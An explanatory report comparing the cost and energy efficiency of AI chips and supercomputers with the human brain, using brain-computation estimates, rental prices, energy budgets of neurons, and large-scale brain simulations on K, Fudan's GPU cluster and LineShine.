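Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the yearly cost of $8.5 billion. Doubling its price would raise the yearly cost to about $9.1 billion. Equipment that lasted only three years would add $4.5 billion to the $8.5 billion, more than seven times the increase from doubling the electricity price.

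Supercomputers have changed in the same direction. At the old target of 20 megawatts, electricity would have cost as much as the computer. Frontier's $600 million contract, spread over five years without interest, comes to $120 million a year. Its average power use of 18 megawatts would cost $18 million a year at the target's rate of $1 million per megawatt.

So a company that wants cheaper computing has more to gain from cheaper or longer-lasting chips than from cheaper electricity. The power supply can still limit how much it builds. If a site has all its chips but must wait a month for its grid connection, almost all its other costs continue. They come to about $660 million for the month, more than a full year's electricity would cost. The owner would gladly pay double for power that arrived a few weeks sooner, which helps explain why some companies generate their own.

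### What a brain's worth of computing costs

Epoch's yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt can be converted into a cost for a given computing speed. Epoch expected the Stargate site in Abilene to have about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026, on about 824 megawatts of IT power. Each megawatt would therefore support about 1,200 H100-equivalents, with a combined peak of 2.4 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second costs about $3,500 a year, or 40 cents an hour.

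At 40 percent utilisation, an owner needs two and a half times as many chips as at full utilisation for the same useful speed. The table gives the cost for Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, Kurzweil's 10^16, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons. All figures are for 8-bit operations, and the last column uses the October rental price of an H100.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Owner's cost at peak speed | Owner's cost at 40% utilisation | Rent at 40% utilisation |
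|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $3,500 a year, $0.40 an hour | $8,900 a year, $1 an hour | $3.50 an hour |
| 10^16 | $35,000 a year, $4 an hour | $89,000 a year, $10 an hour | $35 an hour |
| 10^18 | $3.5 million a year, $400 an hour | $8.9 million a year, $1,000 an hour | $3,500 an hour |

The owner's hourly costs are for chips that are busy day and night. If the chips stood idle half the time, each useful hour would cost nearly twice as much. Work that needs 16-bit numbers also costs about twice as much.

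Rents are about three and a half times the modelled cost, partly because the H100 is an older chip. Colossus needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, of which perhaps 1.2 kilowatts is for computing equipment. Epoch's earlier model, which assumed H100s, put the cost at $10.8 million per megawatt, so each chip would cost its owner about $1.50 an hour. A rent of $2.74 is less than twice that, and it has to cover idle hours as well as profit. Small customers may pay more, since the median advertised price in October was $3.53.

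Newer chips don't yet make rented computing cheaper per operation. The rental price of Nvidia's B200 was $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The chip peaks at about 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so every 10^15 operations per second of peak speed costs about $2.10 an hour, compared with $1.40 on an H100. Customers may accept the higher price because the B200 has more and faster memory.

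64-bit operations are much more expensive than 8-bit ones. Applying Epoch's annual cost factor of 0.24 for equipment to El Capitan's contract gives $144 million a year, and running the machine continuously adds about $22 million for electricity. Dividing the total by its LINPACK speed gives about $92,000 a year, or $10.50 an hour, for 10^15 sustained 64-bit operations per second. This figure excludes the building and staff, but is still ten times the 8-bit cost at 40 percent utilisation.

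Memory could raise the cost of a brain further. A program that stored one byte for every synapse would need 1,250 to 12,500 H100s just to hold that data. Renting them would cost between $3,400 and $34,000 an hour, or $30 million to $300 million a year. For such a program, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would cost less than the memory. The low figures in the table apply only if software can do the brain's work without storing every synapse in a chip's fast memory.

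### How quickly the price of computing falls

In 2013, Tianhe-2 delivered 0.034 exaflop/s for about $390 million, or $11.5 billion per exaflop/s. El Capitan, which joined the TOP500 list in 2024, cost about $330 million per exaflop/s. The price of a 64-bit operation per second fell about 35-fold in those eleven years, though this figure is rough because Tianhe-2's cost is uncertain. On average, a dollar bought about 38 percent more speed each year.

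AI supercomputers have improved at a similar rate. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their 16-bit speed rose 2.5-fold. A dollar therefore bought about 1.3 times as much speed each year, and the price of a given speed halved about every two and a half years. Total cost still rose because buyers built larger machines. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware and a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or $35,000 for each 10^15 FLOP/s. If the trends continue, the leading machine in 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware, at $10,000 for each 10^15 FLOP/s.

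Much of the progress in computing speed per unit of money now comes from low-precision arithmetic. Japan plans to replace Fugaku around 2030 with FugakuNEXT, on a development budget of more than ¥110 billion (about $740 million), according to Tom's Hardware. Fugaku cost about the same in yen. The targets in MEXT (2026) are a 16-bit peak of at least 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about 70 times Fugaku's, and a 64-bit peak of 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about five times Fugaku's. If Japan meets them, the speed each yen buys will have grown over ten years by a factor of about 1.5 a year at 16-bit precision, but only about 1.2 a year at 64-bit.

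Computing prices sometimes rise. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius was raising its hourly rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October. Its customers then got less computing per dollar from the same chips.

### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer

Kurzweil measured progress by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected a personal computer to match the brain by about 2020. Urban used the same measure ten years later. He wrote that $1,000 bought about 10^13 calculations per second in 2015 and that this number had been growing about a thousandfold every decade. On that trend, it would reach 10^16, Kurzweil's figure for the brain, by 2025.

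Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card for gamers, came out in 2025 at a list price of $999. Nvidia advertises about 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and counts multiplications by zero that the card skips. Excluding those, the peak is about 9 × 10^14 for 4-bit numbers and 4.5 × 10^14 for 8-bit numbers. It is about 5.6 × 10^13 for 32-bit numbers, which games commonly use, and less than 10^12 for 64-bit numbers.

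The forecast was therefore too optimistic. The card has about 1/22 of the speed Kurzweil thought a brain needed at 8 bits, and less than 1/100 at 32 bits. From 2015 to 2025, the speed that $1,000 bought rose about 45-fold at 8 bits and only about sixfold at 32 bits, instead of a thousandfold. The comparison understates the gap because $999 buys only the card, not the rest of the computer, and shops have often charged more than the list price. Adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap, but by less than a factor of two, since $1,000 in 2005 was worth well over $1,500 in 2025.

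Kurzweil is much closer to being right if Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10^15 operations per second, is correct. Two cards would almost reach it at their peak 8-bit speed. At 40 percent utilisation it would take five or six cards, which cost about $5,500 at list price.

If computing speed per dollar keeps growing by 30% a year, a $1,000 card will reach 10^16 8-bit operations per second around 2036. That rate comes from AI supercomputers, and consumer cards may improve more slowly as long as manufacturers can sell the same memory and chip-making capacity to data centres. A program that stored every synapse would also need at least 100,000 gigabytes of memory, at one byte per synapse, and the RTX 5080 has 16.

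Someone with $1,000 can already rent Kurzweil's speed for just over a day. At October's transaction price, the money would rent 13 H100s for about 28 hours, and at 40 percent utilisation they would together perform slightly more than 10^16 8-bit operations per second.

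## How large is the energy gap between chips and brains, and what causes it?

If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. LineShine performs about 5.2 × 10^10 64-bit operations per joule, roughly a thousandth as many. JUPITER, the most efficient of the five fastest supercomputers, performs 6.3 × 10^10, so the choice of machine hardly changes the comparison. An H100 chip draws 700 watts and performs about 2.8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule at its peak speed, about an eighteenth of the brain's figure.

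These ratios depend on the estimate used for the brain, and Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. The table shows the gap across that range, including Kurzweil's 10^16, and also covers Rubin, a newer AI chip. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips and a combined 8-bit peak of 7 × 10^20 operations per second, or 7 × 10^12 operations per joule.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain's operations per joule | LineShine (whole machine, 64-bit, sustained) | H100 (chip alone, 8-bit peak) | Rubin (whole site, 8-bit peak) |
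|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | brain 10 times better | chip 6 times better | site 14 times better |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | brain 1,000 times better | brain 18 times better | brain 7 times better |
| 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | brain 10,000 times better | brain 180 times better | brain 70 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | brain 100,000 times better | brain 1,800 times better | brain 700 times better |

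The H100 column overstates the chip's efficiency because it leaves out the power used by the rest of the site. At Colossus, each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts including servers, network and cooling, which cuts its peak to about 1.3 × 10^12 operations per joule. If the chip runs at 40 percent utilisation but still draws full power, its efficiency falls by another factor of 2.5. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second, the brain would then be about 95 times as efficient as a site full of H100s and 18 times as efficient as the Rubin site. *Brain Efficiency*, a blog post by Jake Cannell, also puts the gap at about 100.

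Most of the difference between LineShine and the AI chips comes from precision. For one version of the H100, *Exploiting Parallelism for Fast Feynman Diagrammatics* (2025) gives 0.15 × 10^12 operations per joule at 64 bits and 8.35 × 10^12 at 8 bits. The second figure seems to include operations on zeros, which the chip can skip. Without them it would be about 4.2 × 10^12, still 28 times the 64-bit figure. At 64 bits, the Rubin site would peak at only about 1.3 × 10^10 operations per joule, a quarter of what LineShine sustains.

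### Why some claims are much larger

*ATP consumption in molecular signaling of CA1 Hippocampus neurons* (Rasumov and De Schutter, 2015) reports that the brain uses a millionth of the energy of the fastest supercomputer, which was then Tianhe-2. This is about right for power, since Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the brain uses 20 watts. Writers often say that the brain is also a million times as efficient as a computer, but that is true per operation only if the brain matches Tianhe-2's 34 × 10^15 operations per second. If the brain performs 10^15, as Carlsmith estimates, Tianhe-2 used about 26,000 times as much energy per operation. LineShine has since cut the gap to about 1,000.

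Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, claim an even larger gap, with the brain eight orders of magnitude more efficient than the latest chips. Their claim depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computing speed. Their model puts it at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than 6,000 times Carlsmith's figure. At that speed, a brain would still be only about 110,000 times as efficient as an H100 at 8 bits, so the remaining factor of 900 must come from further assumptions.

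Ma and Guo also conclude that the brain reaches up to 79 percent of the efficiency the Landauer limit allows. That is very hard to believe. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies, whose visual system uses 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, or 10,000 molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. These figures disagree, since 10,000 molecules of ATP release only about 10^-15 joules, but even the lower figure is more than 100,000 times the Landauer limit.

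Estimates from more cautious authors also differ. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as AI hardware in sustained use. Its brain figures correspond to 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, only the upper half of Carlsmith's range. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, assume that the brain performs 10^18 operations per second, which would make it about 18,000 times as efficient as an H100.

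At the other end, *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) finds that the gap has nearly closed. It multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.7 spikes per second and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 signals per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fell below the lower figure, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it. This method counts one operation for each signal that reaches a synapse, whereas Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal.

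### Brains do not perform floating-point operations

Dividing FLOP/s by the brain's 20 watts may seem meaningless, since nothing in a brain adds or multiplies floating-point numbers. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) points out that nobody knows whether the unit of neural computation is the cell, the synapse or the single receptor. Olin-Ammentorp himself calls it reductive to treat a synapse as a multiplication.

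For arithmetic alone, computers are far more energy-efficient than brains. A brain that takes 100 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers uses 2,000 joules, about 10^14 times as much as LineShine uses for a more precise multiplication.

Carlsmith replies that his estimates describe a computer that does the brain's tasks, and do not assume that the brain itself performs anything like FLOP. The figure of 5 × 10^13 operations per joule is therefore best read as the efficiency a computer would need to do those tasks on 20 watts if they took 10^15 FLOP/s. If better software needed only 10^14 FLOP/s, the required efficiency would fall to 5 × 10^12 operations per joule, which the Rubin site already exceeds on paper.

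I find no reason in the objection to abandon the comparison, but it does change what the gap means.

Part of the gap may come from software rather than chips. The reply also holds only if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, and nobody has shown a program that does everything a brain does at that speed.

### Where a brain's 20 watts go

Researchers calculate the brain's 20 watts from how much glucose it takes from the blood, which they measure, for instance, by scanning people who have received a slightly radioactive form of glucose. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so this supplies about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. Cells convert perhaps half of this energy into ATP, and the rest becomes heat straight away.

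The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy, and in infants nearly half, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). The brain's 20-watt figure corresponds to a computer's IT power, because it excludes the organs that feed and cool the brain. The whole body uses about 100 watts, and counting all of it would cut the brain's operations per joule by a factor of five, a far larger reduction than cooling causes in a modern data centre.

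Neurons use most of their signalling energy to pump ions. A neuron at rest keeps sodium outside its membrane. When a spike passes or a signal arrives at a synapse, channels open and sodium flows in. Pumps then push it out, using one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated these flows from the anatomy and electrical behaviour of rodent neurons and calculated the ATP needed to reverse them. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) revised the estimates in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

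| Share of signalling energy | Cortex, 2001 | Cortex, 2012 | Cerebellum, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Receptors on the receiving side of synapses | 34% | 50% | 22% |
| Keeping neurons ready to fire | 13% | 20% | 54% |
| Recycling chemical messengers | 3% | 4% | 3% |

The share for spikes fell because the older budget used squid measurements. In the squid's giant nerve fibre, sodium flows in while potassium flows out, so the two currents partly cancel and the cell needs four times the minimum amount of sodium. Later recordings from mammals showed only about 1.24 times the minimum. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* accepts this correction but says the budgets may underestimate the energy needed to recycle the tiny packets that hold chemical messengers.

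These budgets also leave out housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, which uses 25 to 50 percent of the brain's energy. Howarth and colleagues' total for the cortex, with housekeeping at 25 percent, is 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Measurements in rats range from 33 to 50, so the budget does not yet account for all the energy the tissue uses.

Lennie applied the 2001 method to the human cortex. A spike there uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat, because human neurons are larger and have more synapses. Because each spike uses so much energy, he estimated that cortical neurons average only 0.16 spikes per second. If a strong signal means firing at 50 spikes per second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, and the others have to stay silent. The correction for mammals would raise the average only to about 0.22. Lennie's own upper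 estimate was 0.94, with every uncertain input set to favour lower energy use per spike.

The same numbers also give the energy used per signal. Lennie's figures for the cortex are 19 billion neurons with 17,500 synapses each, so at 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, about 5 × 10^13 signals reach synapses every second. The cortex uses 44 percent of the brain's energy, or about 8.8 watts, which comes to 0.17 picojoules per signal. An H100 at its peak uses 0.35 picojoules for one 8-bit operation. The cortex is therefore only about twice as efficient as the chip if a computer needs one operation to do the work of one signal, but about 200 times as efficient if it needs 100. Much of the uncertainty about the energy gap comes from not knowing how many operations a signal is equivalent to.

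### Communication and computation in the cortex

William Levy and Victoria Calvert instead divided the cortex's energy use by purpose, into communication and computation. In *Brain power*, a commentary on their work, Balasubramanian (2021) explains that communication moves information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does, while computation turns inputs into a new output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating a quantity from its inputs and expressing the answer in the time between its spikes. They count sending spikes along nerve fibres and releasing chemical messengers as communication.

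On these definitions, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* finds that the human cortex spends 0.1 watts on computation and 3.5 watts on long-distance communication, 35 times as much. The ratio depends on how the energy is counted. An earlier version of the paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used a narrower definition of computation and attributed 99.998 percent of the energy use they studied to communication, a ratio of about 50,000.

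The 0.1 watts is not comparable with the power of a whole chip, because a chip also uses power to move data. But the result counts against a common explanation of the brain's efficiency, which is that the brain uses most of its energy for computing while computers use most of theirs to move data. Lee and Bruck support this explanation with the estimate of 10^18 operations per second, but that estimate doesn't show how the brain divides its energy. By Levy and Calvert's accounting, brains also use most of their signalling energy for communication.

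### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip represents 0 and 1 as a low and a high voltage. To change a 0 to a 1, it must charge a wire and the transistors connected to it. Their capacitance, C, is the amount of charge they hold per volt. Charging them to a voltage V takes C × V² of energy from the power supply. Half of this becomes heat during charging, and the other half when the wire discharges. A longer wire has more capacitance, so sending a bit twice as far takes at least twice the energy.

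Halving the voltage would cut the switching energy to a quarter, but leakage limits how far engineers can lower the voltage, because transistors pass a little current even when off. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so if the voltage is too low, it leaks almost as much current when off as it carries when on. Most chips therefore run at about one volt or somewhat less.

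Chips also spend energy on a clock signal, which switches every cycle to keep the circuits in step, even in parts that have nothing to calculate. Two models of neurons on reprogrammable chips show how small calculation's share of the power can be. *A lightweight data-driven spiking neuronal network model of Drosophila olfactory nervous system* models a fruit fly's sense of smell. Its clock generator, memory and leakage took most of the power, while the clock's wiring, signals, logic and multipliers together took only 18.5 percent. In *Large-scale neuromorphic modeling of cortical networks on FPGA*, leakage accounted for 18 percent and switching for 82 percent, mainly from reading and writing memory. Reprogrammable chips are less efficient than purpose-built ones, so the shares in an AI chip will differ.

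Arithmetic on a chip takes many switches because it is exact. An 8-bit multiplier, for example, must produce and add 64 partial results. A neuron needs no such circuit to add its inputs, because the currents from its synapses combine in the cell.

### The cost of fetching data

Researchers still quote the figures that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for the energy chips use. On the chips he described, a floating-point operation took 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules. Fetching 64 bits took 10 to 100 picojoules from a cache, a small memory on the chip, and 1,300 to 2,600 from the main memory outside it. By 2021, according to figures from Google that Lee and Bruck cite, the energy for a 32-bit floating-point operation had fallen from 3.7 to 1.3 picojoules, while a fetch from ordinary main memory still took 1,300.

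AI chips use faster memory stacked beside the processor, and fetching 64 bits from it takes only 250 to 450 picojoules. The newer kind described in *RPU* (2026) needs 3.44 picojoules per bit, or about 28 for an 8-bit number. An H100 at its peak uses about 0.7 picojoules to multiply that number by another and add the result to a total. Fetching the number therefore takes about 40 times as much energy as using it once.

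Some published ratios are far higher. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives 0.02 picojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1,300 picojoules for fetching them, about 64,000 times as much. This ratio is a poor guide to AI chips because it compares one of the least energy-intensive kinds of arithmetic with an energy-intensive kind of memory. AI chips mostly multiply, and they use memory that needs much less energy per bit.

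How much this matters depends on how often the chip uses each number it fetches. For an older generation of chips, *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports that one fetch from main memory takes about as much energy as 200 multiply-and-add operations. A program that uses every fetched number more than about 200 times therefore spends most of its energy on arithmetic. With the newer figures above, the threshold is about 40 uses.

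Companies reach it by serving many users in a batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy for each piece of text with a simple formula:

energy per piece = (m × b + k) / b

Here b is the number of users in the batch, m is the energy for each user's own calculations, and k is the energy for loading the model, which all users share. With one user, each 8-bit multiplication and addition takes at least 28 picojoules for loading and 0.7 for arithmetic. The chip then performs about 7 × 10^10 operations per joule, only slightly more than LineShine does at 64 bits. With 40 users, it performs about 1.4 × 10^12.

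A brain serves only one person. If a chip also serves only one, the brain's energy-efficiency advantage grows from 18 times to about 700 times, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The actual advantage would be larger because the idle parts of the chip also draw power.

### Sparse firing

Researchers have proposed several causes for the brain's efficiency, but their energy savings overlap, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the total. The savings are also mostly calculated rather than measured, because nobody has built a machine that differs from a brain in only one respect.

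Most neurons are silent at any moment, so most synapses are idle. *μBrain*, which describes a chip without a clock, attributes much of the brain's efficiency to working only when a signal arrives.

Sparse firing cannot explain the factor of 18 between the brain and an H100, because Carlsmith's estimate already counts only the spikes that arrive. Otherwise his figure would be far higher than 10^15. Sparse firing adds to the gap only if a chip cannot skip idle synapses. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond, about 1,000 times as often as spikes arrive, could raise the factor from 18 to 18,000. Nvidia's method of skipping zeros saves at most a factor of two. AI models avoid most of this problem because they do not simulate time in millisecond steps.

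The brain's neurons use energy even when they are not firing. By Lennie's figures, spikes and their effects account for only about 13 percent of the cortex's energy use, and keeping cells ready to fire takes 38 percent. But if every neuron fired 100 times a second, the cortex's energy use would be 79 times higher than normal. Theoretical work cited in *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* suggests that low firing rates, and synapses that often fail to pass on a spike, give the most information per unit of energy. Experiments had confirmed this kind of trade-off at one strong synapse in the visual pathway, which may not be typical.

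### Memory beside computation

A brain stores the strength of each synapse in the synapse itself, so it doesn't have to fetch that value from elsewhere. A chip that fetches an 8-bit strength from stacked memory uses 28 picojoules to do so, about 160 times as much energy as the cortex uses in total for each signal. This is probably the largest single cause of the gap for a program that follows every synapse and serves one user, but it explains little of the gap for an AI model that serves hundreds of users at once.

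Building chips this way has given mixed results. UPMEM, which puts small processors inside memory chips, reported that an operation on 64-bit numbers took 170 picojoules instead of 3,010. A later evaluation of the hardware, also cited by Lee and Bruck, found savings of only 11 to 20 percent on some database tasks, while on others the chips used 58 percent more energy than ordinary ones. The saving depends heavily on whether the data for a task can be processed where it is stored.

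The brain's shape also saves energy by keeping its connections short. According to *Making BREAD*, the brain packs its wiring in three dimensions, with many local connections and few distant ones, while a chip's circuits lie mostly flat. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) also lists short wiring among the main causes of the energy gap. Neither paper estimates how much energy this saves.

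### Low voltage and slow signals

Neurons signal with changes of about 0.1 volts, roughly a tenth of a chip's voltage. If everything else were equal, this would cut switching energy by a factor of 100, because that energy depends on the square of the voltage. But a nerve fibre's membrane is extremely thin, so it holds a lot of charge. At the textbook value of one microfarad per square centimetre, a millimetre of fibre 0.3 micrometres thick, Lennie's average, has a capacitance of about 9 picofarads, compared with perhaps 0.2 for a millimetre of wire on a chip. This roughly 45-fold difference cancels most of the saving, leaving a factor of only two or so.

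Lennie's budget supports this, since it implies that a spike uses about 0.7 picojoules per millimetre of fibre, or about 0.2 with the correction for mammals. *RPU* also gives 0.2 picojoules for moving one bit a millimetre across a memory chip. Low voltage therefore does not seem to reduce the energy the brain's wiring uses per millimetre. The brain gains more from the number of synapses each millimetre of wiring reaches. A neuron's 100 millimetres of local fibre serve about 17,500 synapses, or one every 6 micrometres, while a processor and its main memory are typically about a centimetre apart.

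Slower circuits use less energy per operation because they can run at a lower voltage. The plan in DARPA's exascale study was to halve the voltage and cut power by about three quarters, so a reasonable guess is that slower chips could cut energy use by a factor of four. At even lower voltages, leakage dominates because each operation takes longer and the transistors leak current throughout. A slower chip also does less work per second, and chips cost their owners far more than electricity does. Part of the gap therefore exists because running a few chips fast is cheaper than running many slowly.

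### Tolerance of noise

Brains work with unreliable parts. Lennie assumes that half of all spikes fail to cross any given synapse. A digital chip has to perform trillions of switches a second with almost no errors, so it uses enough charge to keep each 0 and 1 distinct. Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that a 2021 graphics chip moved a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched. With hypothetical transistors that needed only one electron, the chip would make about two errors a month and use roughly 1 watt instead of 100.

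This suggests that chips could use up to 100 times less energy, but nobody can build such transistors, and much of the charge in a real chip goes into its wires. Cannell's wider argument about physical limits is also disputed enough that *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* offers money for an assessment of it.

AI chips exploit some tolerance of error by using less precise numbers. Going from 64 to 8 bits on the H100 cuts the energy per operation by a factor of about 28, which is more than half of the 54-fold difference between that chip and LineShine on a logarithmic scale. Going from 8 to 4 bits doubles Rubin's peak speed, which brings the whole site to 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule. A brain performing Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second would still be 3.6 times as efficient, provided that 4-bit numbers are precise enough for the brain's tasks. A 4-bit number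 can take 16 values, while the 4.7 bits that one study found in a synapse correspond to about 26.

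## What happens when a supercomputer simulates a brain?

In 2013, researchers from Japan and Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). K sustained 10.5 petaflop/s on the LINPACK benchmark, according to Dice's *Supercomputer launches world's largest neuronal network simulation* (2013). That is slightly more than the 10^16 operations per second Kurzweil thought a whole brain needed. Yet the simulation ran 2,400 times slower than living tissue and included only about 2 percent of a human brain's neurons.

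Markus Diesmann, who led the team from the Jülich research centre in Germany, predicted that exascale machines would be able to simulate a whole brain cell by cell. Two Chinese groups have since run networks with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but neither network can do what a brain does.

### What the computer does in each time step

A simulation moves time forward in short steps, usually of 0.1 or 1 millisecond. Most large simulations use a simple model of the neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. The cell collects electric charge from incoming signals while some of the charge leaks away. When its voltage reaches a threshold, it fires a spike and resets. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, describe a version they built at Fudan University in Shanghai. In simplified form, its equation is:

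C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V₀) + I

V is the cell's voltage, and V₀ is the voltage it settles at without input. C is the capacitance of its membrane, g is how easily charge leaks out, and I is the current from synapses and background noise.

In each step, every processor first updates its own neurons. For each neuron, it multiplies the rate of change, dV/dt, by the length of the step and adds the result to V, which takes perhaps ten operations. It then lists the neurons that reached the threshold, and the processors exchange these lists. For each spike that arrives, a processor looks up which of its neurons receive it, fetches the strengths of the connecting synapses from memory and adds the current to those neurons. If the synapses can change through learning, it also calculates their new strengths and writes them back to memory.

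The processors do not always have to exchange spikes at every step. In the K simulation, a signal took 1.5 milliseconds to have an effect, so the processors could calculate fifteen steps of 0.1 milliseconds between exchanges (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*).

### Why memory and communication set the pace

The simulated neurons on K fired about 4.5 times a second on average, so their 10.4 trillion synapses carried about 4.7 × 10^13 signals per simulated second. At 100 FLOP per signal, the top of Carlsmith's range, K would have needed less than half a second for this arithmetic at its LINPACK speed. Updating the voltages would have added only a few percent, so K must have spent nearly all of the 40 minutes on something other than these calculations.

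Much of the 40 minutes probably went on looking up spikes. Each of K's processors sent its spikes to every other processor. Each neuron had about 6,000 synapses scattered at random over 82,944 processors, so a processor held a target for only about 7 percent of the spikes it received, but it had to check them all. The network produced nearly 8 billion spikes per simulated second, so a processor had 0.3 microseconds to check each one, about the time needed for a few reads from main memory. Diesmann's group later wrote a new algorithm for exchanging spikes, which made simulations on existing machines significantly faster, according to JARA's *Ready for Exascale*.

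Memory limited the size of the network. Each learning synapse took 24 bytes, but the whole program used about a petabyte, or nearly 100 bytes per synapse, and the rest was mostly bookkeeping. On a machine with so many processors, a neuron that connects to any targets on a given processor usually connects to only one. The program therefore needs a separate list, with its own overhead, for almost every synapse. Kunkel and colleagues report a slightly larger maximum of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, which took all of K's available memory.

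Researchers ran into the same limits on newer machines. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the Fudan model, identifies memory size, memory access and communication as the bottleneck, rather than computation.

### Networks with 86 billion neurons

The Fudan team simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Each simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. Extrapolating from these results suggests that a simulated second would take about 50 seconds even if no neurons fired. At the lower firing rates Carlsmith assumes, the simulation would therefore still run about 50 times slower than a brain.

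Part of the reason is that, as in AI training, the GPUs wait for the slowest one at every step. The team placed neurons that exchange many signals on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half. They also divided the GPUs into groups and sent messages between groups through a few bridge GPUs, so each GPU communicated directly with far fewer others.

With 16 gigabytes per GPU, the machine had about 224 terabytes of GPU memory, less than 5 bytes for each synapse. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Fudan program does not store information about individual synapses. The synapse count is uncertain. Lu and colleagues give averages of 100 inputs per neuron in the cerebellum and 1,000 elsewhere, which add up to about 24 trillion, half the total they state. Both totals are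 well below the 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in most estimates for a human brain.

In September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. It sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1 percent of those nodes' 64-bit peak. LineShine reaches 0.8 percent of its peak on the HPCG benchmark, so HPCG predicts its speed on a brain simulation far better than LINPACK does.

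The messages in this simulation average only 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages headed the same way. It also uses the brain's own delays. Spikes in this model take effect an average of 76 steps later and can travel at any time before then, so the program sends urgent spikes first and the others when the network has room. In tests, the program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast with these methods as with the standard one.

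Adding processors eventually brings smaller gains in speed. When the team spread a model of half a brain over 18,432 nodes instead of 9,216, scaling efficiency fell from 93 to 71 percent because each node had too little calculation to do while it waited for messages.

The main part of the largest run took about 2,900 seconds to compute. Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain activity it simulated, so the slowdown relative to real time is unknown.

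### Detailed cells and the plan for JUPITER

In 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a smaller brain with more realistic cells. Their model of the whole mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The program divided each neuron into many compartments along its branches and calculated voltages and ion flows in each, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, Liarokapis (2025) reports in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

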